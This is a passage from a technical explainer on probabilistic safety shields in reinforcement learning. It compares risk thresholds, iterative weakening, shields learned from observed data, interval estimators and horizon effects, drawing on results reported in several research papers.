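The same number can be stricter in one version than in the other. For the actions with risks of 2%, 4% and 10%, the probabilities of staying safe are 98%, 96% and 90%. A threshold of 0.9 on these probabilities allows all three actions, whereas δ = 0.9 allows only the one with 2% risk. The introduction of the 2020 conference paper can add to the confusion, because it describes a shield that blocks an action when it raises the risk "by more than a threshold δ". This sounds additive, but the paper's formula uses a ratio.

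| Rule | Short corridor (0.02; the safest is 0.001) | Pressing on (0.9; the safest is 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.5 | Blocked | Blocked |
| δ = 0.2 | Blocked | Allowed |
| δ = 0.05 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Additive allowance of 0.05 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Absolute limit θ = 0.05 | Allowed | Blocked, and so is reversing |
| λ = 0.95 on the probability of staying safe | Allowed | Blocked |

### Loosening the shield when progress stalls

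A shield may block an action the agent needs, whatever rule the shield uses. Jansen and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which require some knowledge of the agent's task.

The first, iterative weakening, comes closest to putting the claim about small early risks into practice. When the agent's performance stops improving, the shield lowers δ slightly, which allows more actions. It restores the former value once the agent makes progress again.

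Lowering δ in equal steps loosens the shield by more each time. As δ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in steps of 0.1, the shield allows actions up to 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 times as risky as the safest one. The next step takes δ to 0 and removes the shield. In the warehouse, the robot could press on into the fork-lift, at a risk of 0.9, once δ reached 0.2, but it could not take the short corridor, at a risk of 0.02, until the shield was removed.

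A more basic objection is that the adjustment depends on reward, not on new evidence about danger. If the shield is blocking the only good route, the agent's reward will level off, and loosening the shield may help. But reward also levels off when the agent has found the best policy the shield allows, and then loosening the shield helps only if a blocked action is better. Reward can also level off because the learning algorithm isn't good enough to improve further, in which case the extra risk gains nothing.

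The adjustment can go in the wrong direction. Suppose the warehouse hires new drivers who are more reckless than those in the model. The robot has more collisions, loses 500 points for each, and stops improving. Iterative weakening would then allow riskier actions just as the warehouse became more dangerous. The risks in the shield's table would stay the same, because the method doesn't recalculate them from the robot's experience.

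Restoring δ can also leave the robot stuck again, because if it improved by using a route the shield had blocked, the shield soon blocks that route again. Iterative weakening also changes the shield's restrictions over time, so a convergence guarantee no longer applies. Koenighofer and colleagues explain that a learning algorithm that converges in an ordinary MDP still converges with a shield, as long as the shield's restrictions stay the same.

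Koenighofer and colleagues describe a different schedule, in which the shield relaxes as the agent becomes more proficient and tightens when newly learned behaviour brings the agent close to unsafe states. Iterative weakening, by contrast, gives more freedom to an agent that is struggling. Their schedule seems safer, since a competent agent is less likely to misuse the extra freedom, and it resembles the gradual removal of the shield that worked well for Carr and colleagues. But it moves risk to the later stages of training instead of accepting it early.

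### Writing the goal into the safety requirement

The second remedy, adapted specifications, changes what the shield counts as failure. Suppose the robot can also wait at the junction, with no risk of a collision. A δ-shield then blocks both corridors at every δ above 0, and the robot never delivers anything. An engineer could change the requirement from "do not collide" to "reach the exit without colliding". Waiting for ever would then fail with probability 1. If the robot always reaches the exit unless it collides, the long corridor fails with probability 0.001 and the short one with probability 0.02. The shield now blocks waiting and allows the long corridor, and it also allows the short one if δ is 0.05 or less.

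This solves the problem of the zero-risk action, but the horizon has to be long enough for the robot to finish the task. If the exit is fifteen steps away and the shield's horizon is only ten steps, every action fails with probability 1, so all actions tie for safest and the shield blocks none of them, even one that is certain to cause a collision. Combining the two aims also makes the failure probability harder to interpret, since 2% could mean the risk of a crash or of a late delivery. Jansen and colleagues suggest optimizing performance on the condition that the agent stays sufficiently safe. They prefer this to balancing safety against performance with weights, which they compare to hand-tuning a reward.

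The 2018 paper has a third remedy, which the 2020 conference paper leaves out, for when the shield blocks every route to states where the agent would be further along with its task. The engineer collects the blocked actions that would reopen a route and requires the shield to allow at least one. An optimization program then picks the actions that break the shield's threshold by the smallest total amount. For example, if two blocked corridors lead to the exit with risks of 6% and 9%, the program would normally open only the first.

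This accepts a small risk more precisely than lowering δ does, because it loosens the shield only where the agent needs it. But it requires the engineer to already know which actions lead to progress, so it can help an agent that is stuck but not one that needs to discover whether an unfamiliar route is any good.

### Results in Pac-Man and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield in two simulated environments, with 300 training episodes in each. In Pac-Man, the agent gains 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. The win rate is the share of training episodes in which it cleared the maze:

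| Maze size | Ghosts | Win rate without a shield | Win rate with a shield | Average score without | Average score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.84 | −359.6 | 535.3 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.40 | −195.6 | 253.9 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −220.8 | −40.5 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −129.3 | 339.9 |

The benefit was large in the smallest maze and much smaller with more ghosts. In the largest maze, the shielded agent never won, although it scored far more points than the unshielded one. Jansen and colleagues explain that three or four ghosts can surround Pac-Man, and that a shield looking ten steps ahead cannot prevent this for long enough for Pac-Man to finish the game. Calculating the risk from each ghost separately may have contributed, since it misses this kind of trap.

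In the warehouse, they varied the number of crossings where the shield was active, starting with those nearest the exit, where the traffic was heaviest. The robot earned 20 points for loading a package and 20 for delivering it, with the same bonus and penalties as in Pac-Man:

| Crossings with a shield | Average score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −27.6 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 303 | 0.59 |
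| 8 | 420 | 0.71 |

Each extension of the shield to more crossings improved the results, though going beyond eight made little further difference. These results are little evidence for or against tolerating small risks, because crossings without a shield allowed every action, including those almost certain to end in a collision, which a tolerant shield would still block.

These early results do not test whether tolerating small risks helps. Neither the conference paper nor the earlier version includes an experiment that varies δ, and the conference paper does not report the value it used. The shield also included iterative weakening in every run, so the effect of that feature is unknown. A fair test would train the same agent at δ = 1 and at several lower values, then count the violations during and after training.

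Part of the shield's advantage came from better information. The Pac-Man agent could take into account only the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away, while the shield calculated risks ten steps ahead. Because the agent couldn't represent distant ghosts, it couldn't learn to avoid them, however many accidents it had. Pac-Man was therefore a poor test of the benefits of learning from danger.

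The figures may also depend heavily on the details of the experiment. In the 2018 paper, the win rate during training rose from 0.08 to only 0.52 with the shield in a 9 × 7 maze with one ghost, compared with 0.84 in the paper from two years later. That maze needed the same number of risk calculations as the one in the table. A change in the set-up or chance differences between training runs could explain the gap. Neither paper reports how much results varied between runs.

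## How can a shield be updated from the agent's own observations?

Iterative weakening changes how much risk a shield tolerates, but not its estimates of risk. An engineer can instead keep the limit fixed and revise the estimates as the agent gains experience. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) describes an early scheme in which a program monitors the environment while the shield is running and updates its estimates of the transition probabilities. At regular intervals, the program calculates a new shield from these estimates and replaces the old one.

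In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues build this into the agent's training. They assume that an engineer can list the possible outcomes of each action but doesn't know how likely each one is. In the warehouse, the engineer would know that reversing away from the fork-lift ends in either an escape or a collision, but the robot would have to learn by reversing that the probability of a collision is 0.2.

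### The training loop

The shield uses an absolute limit θ on action risk. If no action in a state meets the limit, it falls back on an additive allowance, κ:

- if at least one action has a risk of θ or less, the shield allows every such action;
- otherwise, it allows every action whose risk is at most κ above the lowest risk in that state.

By default, θ is 0.05, κ is 0.01 and the horizon is 100 steps. Suppose the robot has met the fork-lift and the shield uses the true risks, 0.2 for reversing and 0.9 for continuing. Both are above θ, so the fallback applies. It allows only actions with a risk of up to 0.21, so the robot reverses. The shield ignores risks the robot has already taken, so θ does not limit the risk of a whole run.

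Training then works as follows:

1. Before the first episode, the program estimates the MDP from an empty record and calculates a shield from that estimate.
2. At each step, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated long-run reward among those the shield allows. With probability ε = 0.05, it instead picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones.
3. The program records what the action led to, and the agent updates its reward estimates.
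4. After every u episodes, the program estimates the MDP again from the whole record, calculates a new shield, and training continues. The default for u is 1,000.

The agent uses Q-learning with a table instead of the neural network used in the Snake experiment. It also loses reward for violations, which gives it an incentive to avoid danger apart from the shield.

### From counts to probabilities

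Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, a violation or no violation, and its true risk is 1%. The observed frequency is a poor guide at first, because an action that has gone well three times would get a risk of zero. Brorholt and colleagues compare three better methods. The simplest gives a single number for each outcome:

(nᵢ + w − 1) / (n + k(w − 1))

Here n is the number of times the agent has taken the action, nᵢ is the number of times outcome i followed, and k is the number of possible outcomes. The weight w adds imaginary observations to each outcome. At the paper's setting of w = 10, each outcome starts with nine. With two possible outcomes, the estimated risk is therefore 9/18, or 50%, before the agent has tried the action. After 100 trials with one violation, the estimate is 8.5%, and it falls below 5% after about 200 trials.

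A single number doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. The other two methods produce an interval MDP, in which each transition probability has a range. One calculates the range from Hoeffding's inequality, which Jansen and colleagues suggested for deciding how long to watch the fork-lifts. In its standard form, the range extends on each side of the estimate by

√( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

where α is the accepted probability that the range is wrong. Brorholt and colleagues accept a total error probability of 0.1 and divide it among all the uncertain transitions, so with 1,000 of them each gets α = 0.0001. In return they get a statistical guarantee: with a probability of at least 90%, every range contains the true value. They do not divide the 0.1 among successive updates, so the chance that some range is wrong at some point during training can be higher.

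Certainty of this kind takes many trials. To show that a 1% risk lies below 5%, the agent needs a range that extends at most 4 percentage points above the estimate. That requires ln(20,000) / (2 × 0.04²) ≈ 3,100 trials for one action in one state.

The inequality requires this many trials partly because it allows for as much random variation as an event with a probability near 50% would have, even when the event is rare. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact binomial distribution. With this interval and the same α, 400 trials with four violations are enough. The paper also proves that a shield calculated from a learned model can be sound for the real environment, whose probabilities are unknown.

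However, neither kind of interval can show that an outcome is impossible. If an outcome never occurs in 400 trials, the Clopper–Pearson interval for its probability still extends up to 2.4%. A common workaround, mentioned in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is to assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 5%, about 180 trials without an outcome would rule it out with an error probability of 0.0001. Brorholt and colleagues avoid the problem by having the engineer list the possible outcomes.

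Their default is the third method, linearly updated intervals. Each end of the range moves towards the data according to

new limit = (m × old limit + nᵢ) / (m + n)

where m is the number of observations the old limit counts for. The value of m is 10 while the data agree with the old limits. It drops to 5 when they conflict, so that surprising data have more influence. If the range starts out covering everything from 0 to 1, then 100 trials with one violation narrow it to between 0.9% and 10%. After about 240 trials, the top of the range falls below 5%.

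| Method | Estimated risk before any trials | Trials to show that a 1% risk is below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, w = 10 | 50% | about 200 |
| Linearly updated interval, m = 10 | 0–100% | about 240 |
| Clopper–Pearson interval, α = 0.0001 | 0–100% | about 400 |
| Hoeffding interval, α = 0.0001 | 0–100% | about 3,100 |

These figures assume that violations occur in exactly 1% of the trials. They also show that the linearly updated interval can narrow faster than the evidence justifies, which is why it has no guarantee. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the interval is only 0.1 percentage points wide, but the observed frequency of heads is typically off by about half a percentage point, so the interval usually misses the true value. The estimates from all three methods that Brorholt and colleagues compare still approach the true probabilities if the agent keeps trying every action.

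### Assuming the worst or the best

A range of probabilities leads to a range of risks, and the shield's designer has to decide which end the shield should use. Suppose an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic-estimate shield uses 10% and allows it.

The calculation again runs backwards from the violation. For a robust shield, it is

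V_h(s) = min_a max_P Σ_s′ P(s′) · V_(h−1)(s′)

where P ranges over all the probabilities that fit the intervals for action a in state s and add up to 1. At each step, the agent picks the safest action and the calculation then picks the most dangerous probabilities the data allow. An optimistic-estimate shield replaces the max with a second min.

Uncertainty about risk grows over successive steps. Suppose the robot has learned that it meets the forklift in the short corridor with a probability between 5% and 15%, and that reversing then fails with a probability between 10% and 30%. The risk of entering the corridor is then between 0.5% and 4.5%. The upper bound is three times the lower bound for each individual probability, but nine times the lower bound for the combined risk.

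This effect can be very large over a horizon of 100 steps. Suppose an agent has to pass through 100 states in a row, each with a small chance of a violation. To keep the total risk under 5%, a robust shield needs an upper limit of about 0.05% for each state. Even if the agent never has a violation, reaching that limit takes about 19,500 trials in every state with linearly updated intervals, and almost 19 million with Hoeffding intervals at α = 0.0001. This is consistent with the experiments, where the robust shield with Hoeffding intervals sometimes never became precise enough to apply θ and had to keep using the fallback.

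### Why a robust shield can get stuck

More data should narrow the ranges and make a robust shield less strict. But the data come from the agent, and the shield limits what the agent can do. If the shield blocks an action because it is untried, the agent cannot collect the data that would narrow the range, so the action stays blocked. Brorholt and colleagues observed that learning can fail this way in practice, even when the blocked actions are perfectly safe.

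After the robot has made enough trips on its familiar route, which has a 1% risk, the top of that route's estimated risk range drops below 5%. The range for the new route, which the robot has never used, still reaches almost 100%, so the shield blocks that route. Further trips add evidence only about the familiar route. A robust shield would also block a route that had destroyed nine out of ten robots, because it does not distinguish between a known danger and a lack of information.

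The fallback can increase risk by making the agent take a known risk when it has too little data on a safer action. Suppose a robot has made one manoeuvre 1,000 times, with 80 violations, and another 20 times, with none. With linearly updated intervals, the worst-case risks are 8.9% and 33%. Both exceed θ, so the fallback allows only worst-case risks up to 9.9%, and the robot has to keep making the manoeuvre that fails 8% of the time. If the true risk of the other manoeuvre is 2%, the shield makes a violation four times as likely.

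At the very start, however, the fallback can have the opposite effect. In a state where every action could lead to a violation, a robust shield with no data may give all of them a worst-case risk close to 100%. These risks are then within κ of one another, so the shield allows every action until the first update separates the estimates.

### Two ways to explore blocked actions

One remedy is an optimistic-estimate shield, which allows the new route at once because the low end of the route's estimated risk range is close to zero. The agent can then decide how often to use the route based on its reward estimates, and the shield blocks the route only when recorded outcomes show that it is dangerous. This follows the reinforcement learning principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty.

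How much harm this causes depends on the kind of interval. With linearly updated intervals, a single violation in the first nine trials raises the bottom of the range above 5%, so the shield blocks the action at its next update. With Hoeffding intervals at α = 0.0001, the shield blocks an action with a 20% risk only after about 220 trials, including about 44 violations. For an action with a 6% risk, just above the limit, it needs about 50,000 trials, including about 3,000 violations. The near-certainty that makes the robust version trustworthy therefore makes the optimistic version slow to react, and it gives almost no protection against such risks.

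The other remedy is to let the random picks in step 2 of the loop include actions the shield blocks. Brorholt and colleagues do this, whereas ordinary ε-greedy exploration with a shield would pick only from the allowed actions. With their method, a robot with two routes takes the blocked one on 2.5% of its trips, so it needs about 9,600 trips to make the 240 trials that would clear a 1% risk with linearly updated intervals. With Hoeffding intervals, it needs about 124,000 trips. A safer path that starts with two blocked actions in a row is even harder to find, because the agent would have to pick both by chance.

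Random exploration also exposes the agent to dangers it already knows about. The robot that has met the fork-lift would still press on in one of every forty meetings, as often as it did without a shield, because the shield doesn't restrict random picks. An optimistic-estimate shield would block pressing on once there was enough evidence against it. Brorholt and colleagues suggest replacing the uniform random choice with one that favours states and actions the agent has rarely tried, which would avoid some of these pointless violations.

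Neither random exploration nor optimism ensures that the accepted risk is small, as the original claim requires, because the risk of an untried action is unknown. Random exploration limits how often the agent takes such risks, while optimism limits the risk only after the agent has gathered enough evidence. If an untried action is fatal nine times out of ten, neither method reveals this before the first attempt.

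### Five simulated tasks

Brorholt and colleagues tested the method on five tasks:

| Task | States | What the agent has to do | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Keep a minimum vertical distance from a passing plane | The other plane changes altitude at random, and the agent's own plane sometimes fails to follow instructions |
| Antlion | 400 | Get past a stationary predator to reach a goal | The agent may slip towards the predator, more often when it is close |
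| Sinkholes | 400 | Reach one of several goals with different rewards | The agent may slip in a random direction and fall into a hole |
| Crossroads | 202 | Choose one of two roads and follow it for 100 steps | The more rewarding road carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state |
| Gravity | 2,000 | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well, or leave early by an exit | The well may drag the agent in, more often when it is close |

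They compared 21 configurations and ran each one 100 times, far more than in most of the experiments described so far. For each final policy, they measured the average reward over 1,000 episodes and used a model checker to calculate the exact probability of a violation. They also trained an agent without a shield and another with an oracle shield, which applied the same rule to the true probabilities.

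During training, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations as the oracle shield in most tasks. The unshielded agent was generally less safe, and much less safe in the crossroads and gravity tasks. Penalties for violations did not deter it there because it received rewards more often than penalties. In the gravity task, its final policy led to a violation in 99.2% of runs.

In the gravity task, the agent with the default adaptive shield had a final-policy risk of 3.9% and an average reward of 8.27. With the oracle shield, the risk was 4.5% and the reward 19.86. The two agents were about equally safe, so most of the difference in reward comes from not knowing the probabilities. Without them, the adaptive shield had to block actions that the oracle shield would have allowed.

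The choice of estimator mattered most in the sinkholes and gravity tasks, where the goals or checkpoints are far apart and a good route is harder to find. In the antlion task, the agent with the point-estimate shield hardly ever left the area around its starting point, probably because of its prior. If a move has two possible outcomes, one of them a slip towards the predator, the prior's nine imaginary slips make the outcomes look about equally likely until the agent has tried the move many times. This is surprising because, in theory, the point-estimate method needs the fewest trials to allow a safe action. The result may be due more to the choice of w = 10 than to point estimates themselves, but Brorholt and colleagues did not vary the priors.

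### Where the robust shield was less safe

In the aircraft task, the default robust shield did not produce the safest final policy. The agent's final-policy risk with this shield was 8.3%, even though θ was 5%. Shields based on optimistic assumptions gave the agent more chance to discover safer behaviour.

Brorholt and colleagues attribute this to the shield's tendency to keep the agent on paths it already knows. The agent found an imperfect route early, and the shield later forced it to stay there. This was unusually likely in the aircraft task because the other plane moves at random, so its behaviour takes more data to learn than a fixed obstacle does, and the shield relied mostly on the fallback. The two manoeuvres above, with risks of 8% and 2%, illustrate how that can happen. The agent also earned slightly more reward than with the oracle shield, because it took slightly more risk.

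This is the best evidence so far that refusing unknown risks can leave an agent with a more dangerous policy. It concerns the final policy's risk, whereas the delivery drone experiment showed only that some tolerance improved learning and reward. But it comes from one of five tasks. The comparison also leaves out the violations each estimator led to during training, so it does not show whether exploring more freely prevented more violations than it caused.

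The comparison between the two ways of choosing random actions also supports exploration. When the agent could choose only from the actions the shield allowed, it stopped trying new ones once the shield had cleared one route. In some tasks this made no significant difference to reward because the first route was good enough, but in the antlion and gravity tasks the agent missed more promising routes. In the main comparison, every agent with a robust shield could explore randomly outside it, so these agents would probably have got stuck more often if the shield had been strictly enforced.

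### Updating the shield too soon

Frequent updates sound like an obvious improvement, since they put new data to use sooner. Brorholt and colleagues varied the number of episodes between updates, with the robust shield and linearly updated intervals. Each cell gives the average reward followed by the final-policy risk:

| Task | Every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 1,500 | Every 2,000 |
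|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94; 12.9% | 14.99; 10.5% | 14.89; 8.3% | 14.81; 7.8% | 14.72; 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74; 9.7% | −10.46; 11.0% | 5.27; 4.5% | 6.17; 3.7% | 6.06; 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71; 5.4% | 84.78; 4.1% | 57.05; 3.6% | 54.40; 3.6% | 57.93; 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32; 0.0% | 2.95; 1.9% | 8.27; 3.9% | 11.02; 3.5% | 12.92; 8.2% |

Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single update interval is best for all the tasks. In the crossroads task, the reward was 5.12 and the risk 0.0% at every interval. In the antlion task, updating every 250 or 500 episodes gave less reward and more risk. The aircraft's risk fell from 12.9% to 7.0% as updates became less frequent, while its reward stayed almost the same. The sinkholes agent earned the most reward with updates every 500 episodes. In the gravity task, less frequent updates brought more reward but generally more risk.

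One possible explanation for the antlion and aircraft results is that an early update fixes the shield's preferences using very little data. Before the first update, the fallback may allow almost everything in dangerous states. An agent whose shield first changes after 2,000 episodes then has eight times as long to explore under these loose restrictions as one whose shield changes after 250. If so, the delay unintentionally controls early risk, and the aircraft results fit the original claim that more freedom at first leads to a safer policy at the end. In the gravity results, by contrast, the agent with the longest delay had the highest risk, 8.2%, while the one with the shortest delay had none. Its reward of −2.32 suggests that it reached few or no checkpoints, since every step carried a small penalty.

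Another explanation is that each update disrupts learning. A new shield changes which actions are available, so the agent in effect faces a different environment. The first update was usually the largest change. In the antlion, sinkholes and gravity tasks, the agent's reward dropped at the first update, then recovered as the policy adapted. An agent that gets a new shield every 250 episodes has to adapt much more often. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the first update at 1,000 episodes and varying only the later ones. Counting the training violations for each delay would also show how much risk the extra freedom added.

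Most of the improvement in the estimated model came with the first update as well. Later data made the estimates more precise for the transitions the agent used often, but hardly changed the average over the whole model, because the agent seldom took the other transitions. Brorholt and colleagues do not regard this as a fault, since learning the exact risk of a state that a good policy avoids would require visiting it, and the information would be of little use.

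### Looking too few steps ahead

The horizon had a much larger effect on risk than the timing of updates, at least in two of the tasks:

| Horizon in steps | Crossroads: reward; risk | Gravity: reward; risk |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57; 40.1% | 24.61; 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57; 40.1% | 22.16; 21.5% |
| 50 | 9.57; 40.1% | 19.36; 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57; 40.1% | 13.55; 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12; 0.0% | 8.27; 4.0% |
| 150 | 5.12; 0.0% | 3.81; 2.5% |
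| 200 | 5.12; 0.0% | 1.24; 1.5% |

In the crossroads task, the agent took the rewarding but dangerous road with every horizon up to 75 steps, and 40.1% of runs had a violation, the same share as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps, it took the safe road and had no violations. Brorholt and colleagues do not give the risk at each step of the dangerous road, but it cannot have been constant. A constant risk of about 0.5% a step would add up to 40.1% over 100 steps, but also to 6% over the first 12 steps and 32% over the first 75, so a shield with a limit of 5% and either of those horizons would have blocked the road.

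Most of the danger must therefore lie near the end of the road. If the first 75 steps carry a risk of at most 5%, the last 25 carry a risk of at least 37%. An agent at the junction with a horizon of 75 steps cannot take those last 25 into account. Once it has set off, the danger comes within its horizon, but it has no other road to take, so the fallback has to let it continue. Recalculating the shield from better data would not help, since the estimates are correct for the steps they cover.

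The gravity task has a more gradual version of the same problem. Later checkpoints are riskier, and a shield with a short horizon lets the agent get too close to the well before the danger falls within that horizon. Each increase in the horizon made the final policy safer but less rewarding. The horizon made little difference in the antlion and sinkholes tasks. In the aircraft task, increasing it beyond 25 steps made no difference because episodes end after 20.

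In the crossroads task, the shield with a short horizon estimated the risk at less than 5% when it was actually 40.1%. Nobody had decided to accept the extra risk, though a short horizon can look like a tolerant shield because the agent has more freedom and earns more reward.

### What the method still assumes

These are small simulated tasks with at most 2,000 states, compared with roughly 10^12 for the safety model of the classic Pac-Man maze. The program keeps a separate count for each outcome of each action in every state, so observations at one junction don't improve its estimates for a similar one. In a large environment, it would have little data on most states. Recalculating the model and the shield was already the most computationally demanding part of the method.

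The engineer also has to know every possible outcome in advance. If the engineer leaves one out, data about the others can't make the shield account for it. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues relax this requirement in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) by learning a model of a partly unknown environment along with the shield.

Brorholt and colleagues also assume that the environment does not change. If it does, old observations can hide a new danger. Suppose a robot has used a corridor 1,000 times with 10 collisions, and then the warehouse hires reckless drivers who raise the risk to 10%. After another 100 trips with 10 collisions, the overall collision frequency is only 1.8%. It reaches 5% only after 800 trips among the new drivers, with 80 collisions. This is still better than iterative weakening, but it is slow. A program that gave more weight to recent trips would detect the change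 sooner, although its estimates would be less precise while conditions stayed the same.

In all the experiments, θ stayed fixed throughout training, so the shield became more or less strict only because its estimates changed. As future work, Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic-estimate shield to encourage exploration, then gradually tightening the safety threshold. This is almost the reverse of the schedule that Koenighofer and colleagues describe, in which the shield relaxes as the agent becomes more proficient. Brorholt's schedule would also test the original claim directly if the researchers compared the total violations from the permissive early stage with those the final policy avoids.

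## What if there is no model to compute a shield from?

Brorholt and colleagues needed a list of every action's possible outcomes before training could begin. For a new robot in an unfamiliar building, the engineer may not have one. The robot can still learn a shield from violations, which show both what is dangerous and how its actions lead there. But engineers often know what is dangerous without knowing exactly how the robot moves. They can decide without an experiment that hitting a wall counts as a violation, but they need to test how far the robot slides on a wet floor. The robot can do that test by braking far from any wall. Whether a method needs violations therefore depends largely on whether the engineer already knows what is dangerous.

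### Building a model from violations

Tappler and colleagues start without any states, transitions or probabilities. The engineer supplies only a definition of a violation and a function that reduces each state to the features relevant to safety. For their agent, which crosses a grid with pits and slippery tiles, the function keeps the terrain type and the directions of any neighbouring pits, and drops the agent's coordinates.

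After every 1,000 episodes, an algorithm called IOALERGIA builds an MDP from the record of all episodes so far. It arranges the recorded sequences in a tree, where sequences that begin the same way share a branch. It then merges points in the tree if what happened after them differs no more than chance would explain, and turns the counts into probabilities. The program uses this MDP to calculate a shield that looks two steps ahead and applies a relative threshold of 0.95 to the probability of staying safe.

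The first shield allows everything, because there are no data yet. Later models still have gaps where the agent has never tried an action. During training, Tappler and colleagues assume that an untried action leaves the agent in the same state, so the shield treats it as harmless. They chose this because a shield that blocked untried actions would prevent exploration. For the final shield, which stays on after training, they propose the opposite assumption, that an untried action leads straight to a violation. Their experiments do not compare the two assumptions.

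The permissive assumption treats an untried action as one that changes nothing. The agent could repeat such an action for ever without a violation, so the model gives it a risk of exactly zero. Suppose the warehouse robot has often reversed away from the fork-lift, which fails 20% of the time, but has never tried pressing on. Reversing has a 0.8 probability of staying safe, while pressing on is assigned a probability of 1. Because 0.8 is less than 0.95 × 1, the paper's formula makes the shield block reversing and force the robot to press on until the next update. This is probably rare, because the agent spends its first 1,000 episodes unrestricted and picks at random about 40% of the time, so it has usually tried every action in the states it visits often.

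Tappler and colleagues tested the method on 24 grids (three layouts in eight sizes each), with 30 runs per grid. In the zigzag layout, the direct way to the goal crosses slippery tiles beside pits. The shield made almost no difference in the three smallest zigzag grids. In the fourth smallest, the average reward rose above zero after about 10,000 episodes with the shield and 15,000 without. In the two largest, the unshielded agent still did not reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. The results were similar in a layout with walls. In the third layout, the shield made little difference at any size, possibly because the pits were farther from the best paths.

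In the layout with walls, the shield helped only when the learned model had fewer states than the grid had tiles. A likely reason is that one fall then gives the shield information about every pit with similar surroundings. Brorholt's method cannot generalize this way because it counts outcomes separately in every state.

In the fourth zigzag grid, early policies still fell into a pit almost every time, and the shielded agent began to reach the goal only after about 7,000 episodes. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that the agent "needs to experience some safety violations" to learn what is unsafe. They argue that the shield reduces the number of violations because it speeds up learning, and a good policy in these grids rarely falls. That supports the idea that faster learning prevents violations, but the agent's early risks were large.

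### Judging an action by its neighbours

Counting outcomes does not work for a car that senses its surroundings by lidar, which measures distances with laser light, because the car almost never gets the same readings twice. In one set of experiments, a shield that stored every fatal combination of readings and action never intervened during training.

The experiments come from *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024). The paper's own shield, ADVICE, looks for similar combinations instead of identical ones. The agent first trains for 1,000 episodes without a shield. ADVICE labels a combination unsafe if it led directly to a crash, and safe if it led directly to the goal or came at the very start of an episode. It discards the rest as inconclusive. A neural network then learns to represent each combination as a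 point, with points close together if they have the same label and far apart if they don't.

When the agent proposes an action, ADVICE finds the five nearest labelled points and allows the action if at least K of them are safe. K starts at 4 and can vary from 3 to 5. If the action fails this check, ADVICE tests a range of alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimated reward among those that pass. If none pass, the agent takes its original action, though choosing the alternative with the most safe neighbours would seem more cautious.

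The labels also cover only the last action before a crash. A car that enters a bend too fast may be certain to crash several steps later, but ADVICE never labels the moment when the car should have slowed down. The network may still place that moment near the unsafe points if the readings are similar. Otherwise, the shield has the same weakness as one with a very short horizon.

Bethell and colleagues tested ADVICE on a simulated car that had to navigate around obstacles, with five runs per method. They report about half as many violations as with earlier methods for agents that start without a model. With six randomly placed obstacles, the shielded car averaged 50 to 58 violations, depending on the settings, in what appear to be 1,000 episodes. It earned somewhat less reward than with the other methods, because it took longer routes and the reward function penalized moving away from the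 goal. When the researchers doubled the time limit to 2,000 steps, its reward came close to that of the other methods.

The main graphs start counting violations after episode 1,000, when protection begins. Until then, the car has no more protection than an ordinary agent. Switching the shield on earlier prevents some early crashes but gives the network fewer examples to learn from. In the experiments, an earlier shield was less effective at preventing crashes, and the car reached the goal less often.

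An engineer may not have to accept these early crashes in every new environment. Bethell and colleagues trained a shield among randomly placed obstacles, then reused it where the obstacles formed a wall. It cut violations by more than half over 1,000 episodes. The experiment did not test whether shields also transfer from simulation to real machines. If they do, all the early crashes could happen in simulation.

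### Reacting to recent crashes

ADVICE adjusts K after every episode by comparing the agent's recent record with its longer one. Let r be the share of the last 3 episodes that ended in a violation, d the share of the last 25, and s = √(d(1 − d)). The rule is:

- if r > d + s, raise K by one, which makes the shield stricter;
- if r < d − s, lower K by one, which makes it more permissive;
- otherwise, leave K alone.

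Suppose the car has just crashed for the first time in 25 episodes. Then r is 0.33 and d + s is about 0.24, so the shield becomes stricter. If the car had also crashed once earlier in those 25 episodes, d + s would be 0.35, and the new crash would not make the shield stricter. With six crashes in 25 episodes, even two crashes in the last three episodes leave r just below d + s. The rule responds only to a rise in the crash rate, so an agent that steadily crashes in a quarter of its episodes does not trigger it.

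Loosening the shield is harder, because the lower limit, d − s, is negative whenever d is above zero but below one half, and r can never be negative. An example in the paper's appendix shows the program lowering K when r equals the lower limit. At low crash rates, this happens only after a whole window without a crash, when both are zero. In effect, the shield loosens after the agent has gone 25 episodes without a violation.

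This is a better signal than the stalled reward that triggers iterative weakening, because a rise in collisions makes the shield stricter, not looser. But only K changes. The labelled points still come from the first 1,000 episodes, so the shield may not detect a new kind of danger no matter how often the robot encounters it. Bethell and colleagues also argue mathematically that an adjustable K does better in the long run than a fixed one, but their proof assumes that K settles at its best value.

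### Learning from harmless steps

A shield that is given a definition of danger, such as being too close to an obstacle, only needs to predict where the robot will go. Every step then tests its predictions, even if nothing goes wrong.

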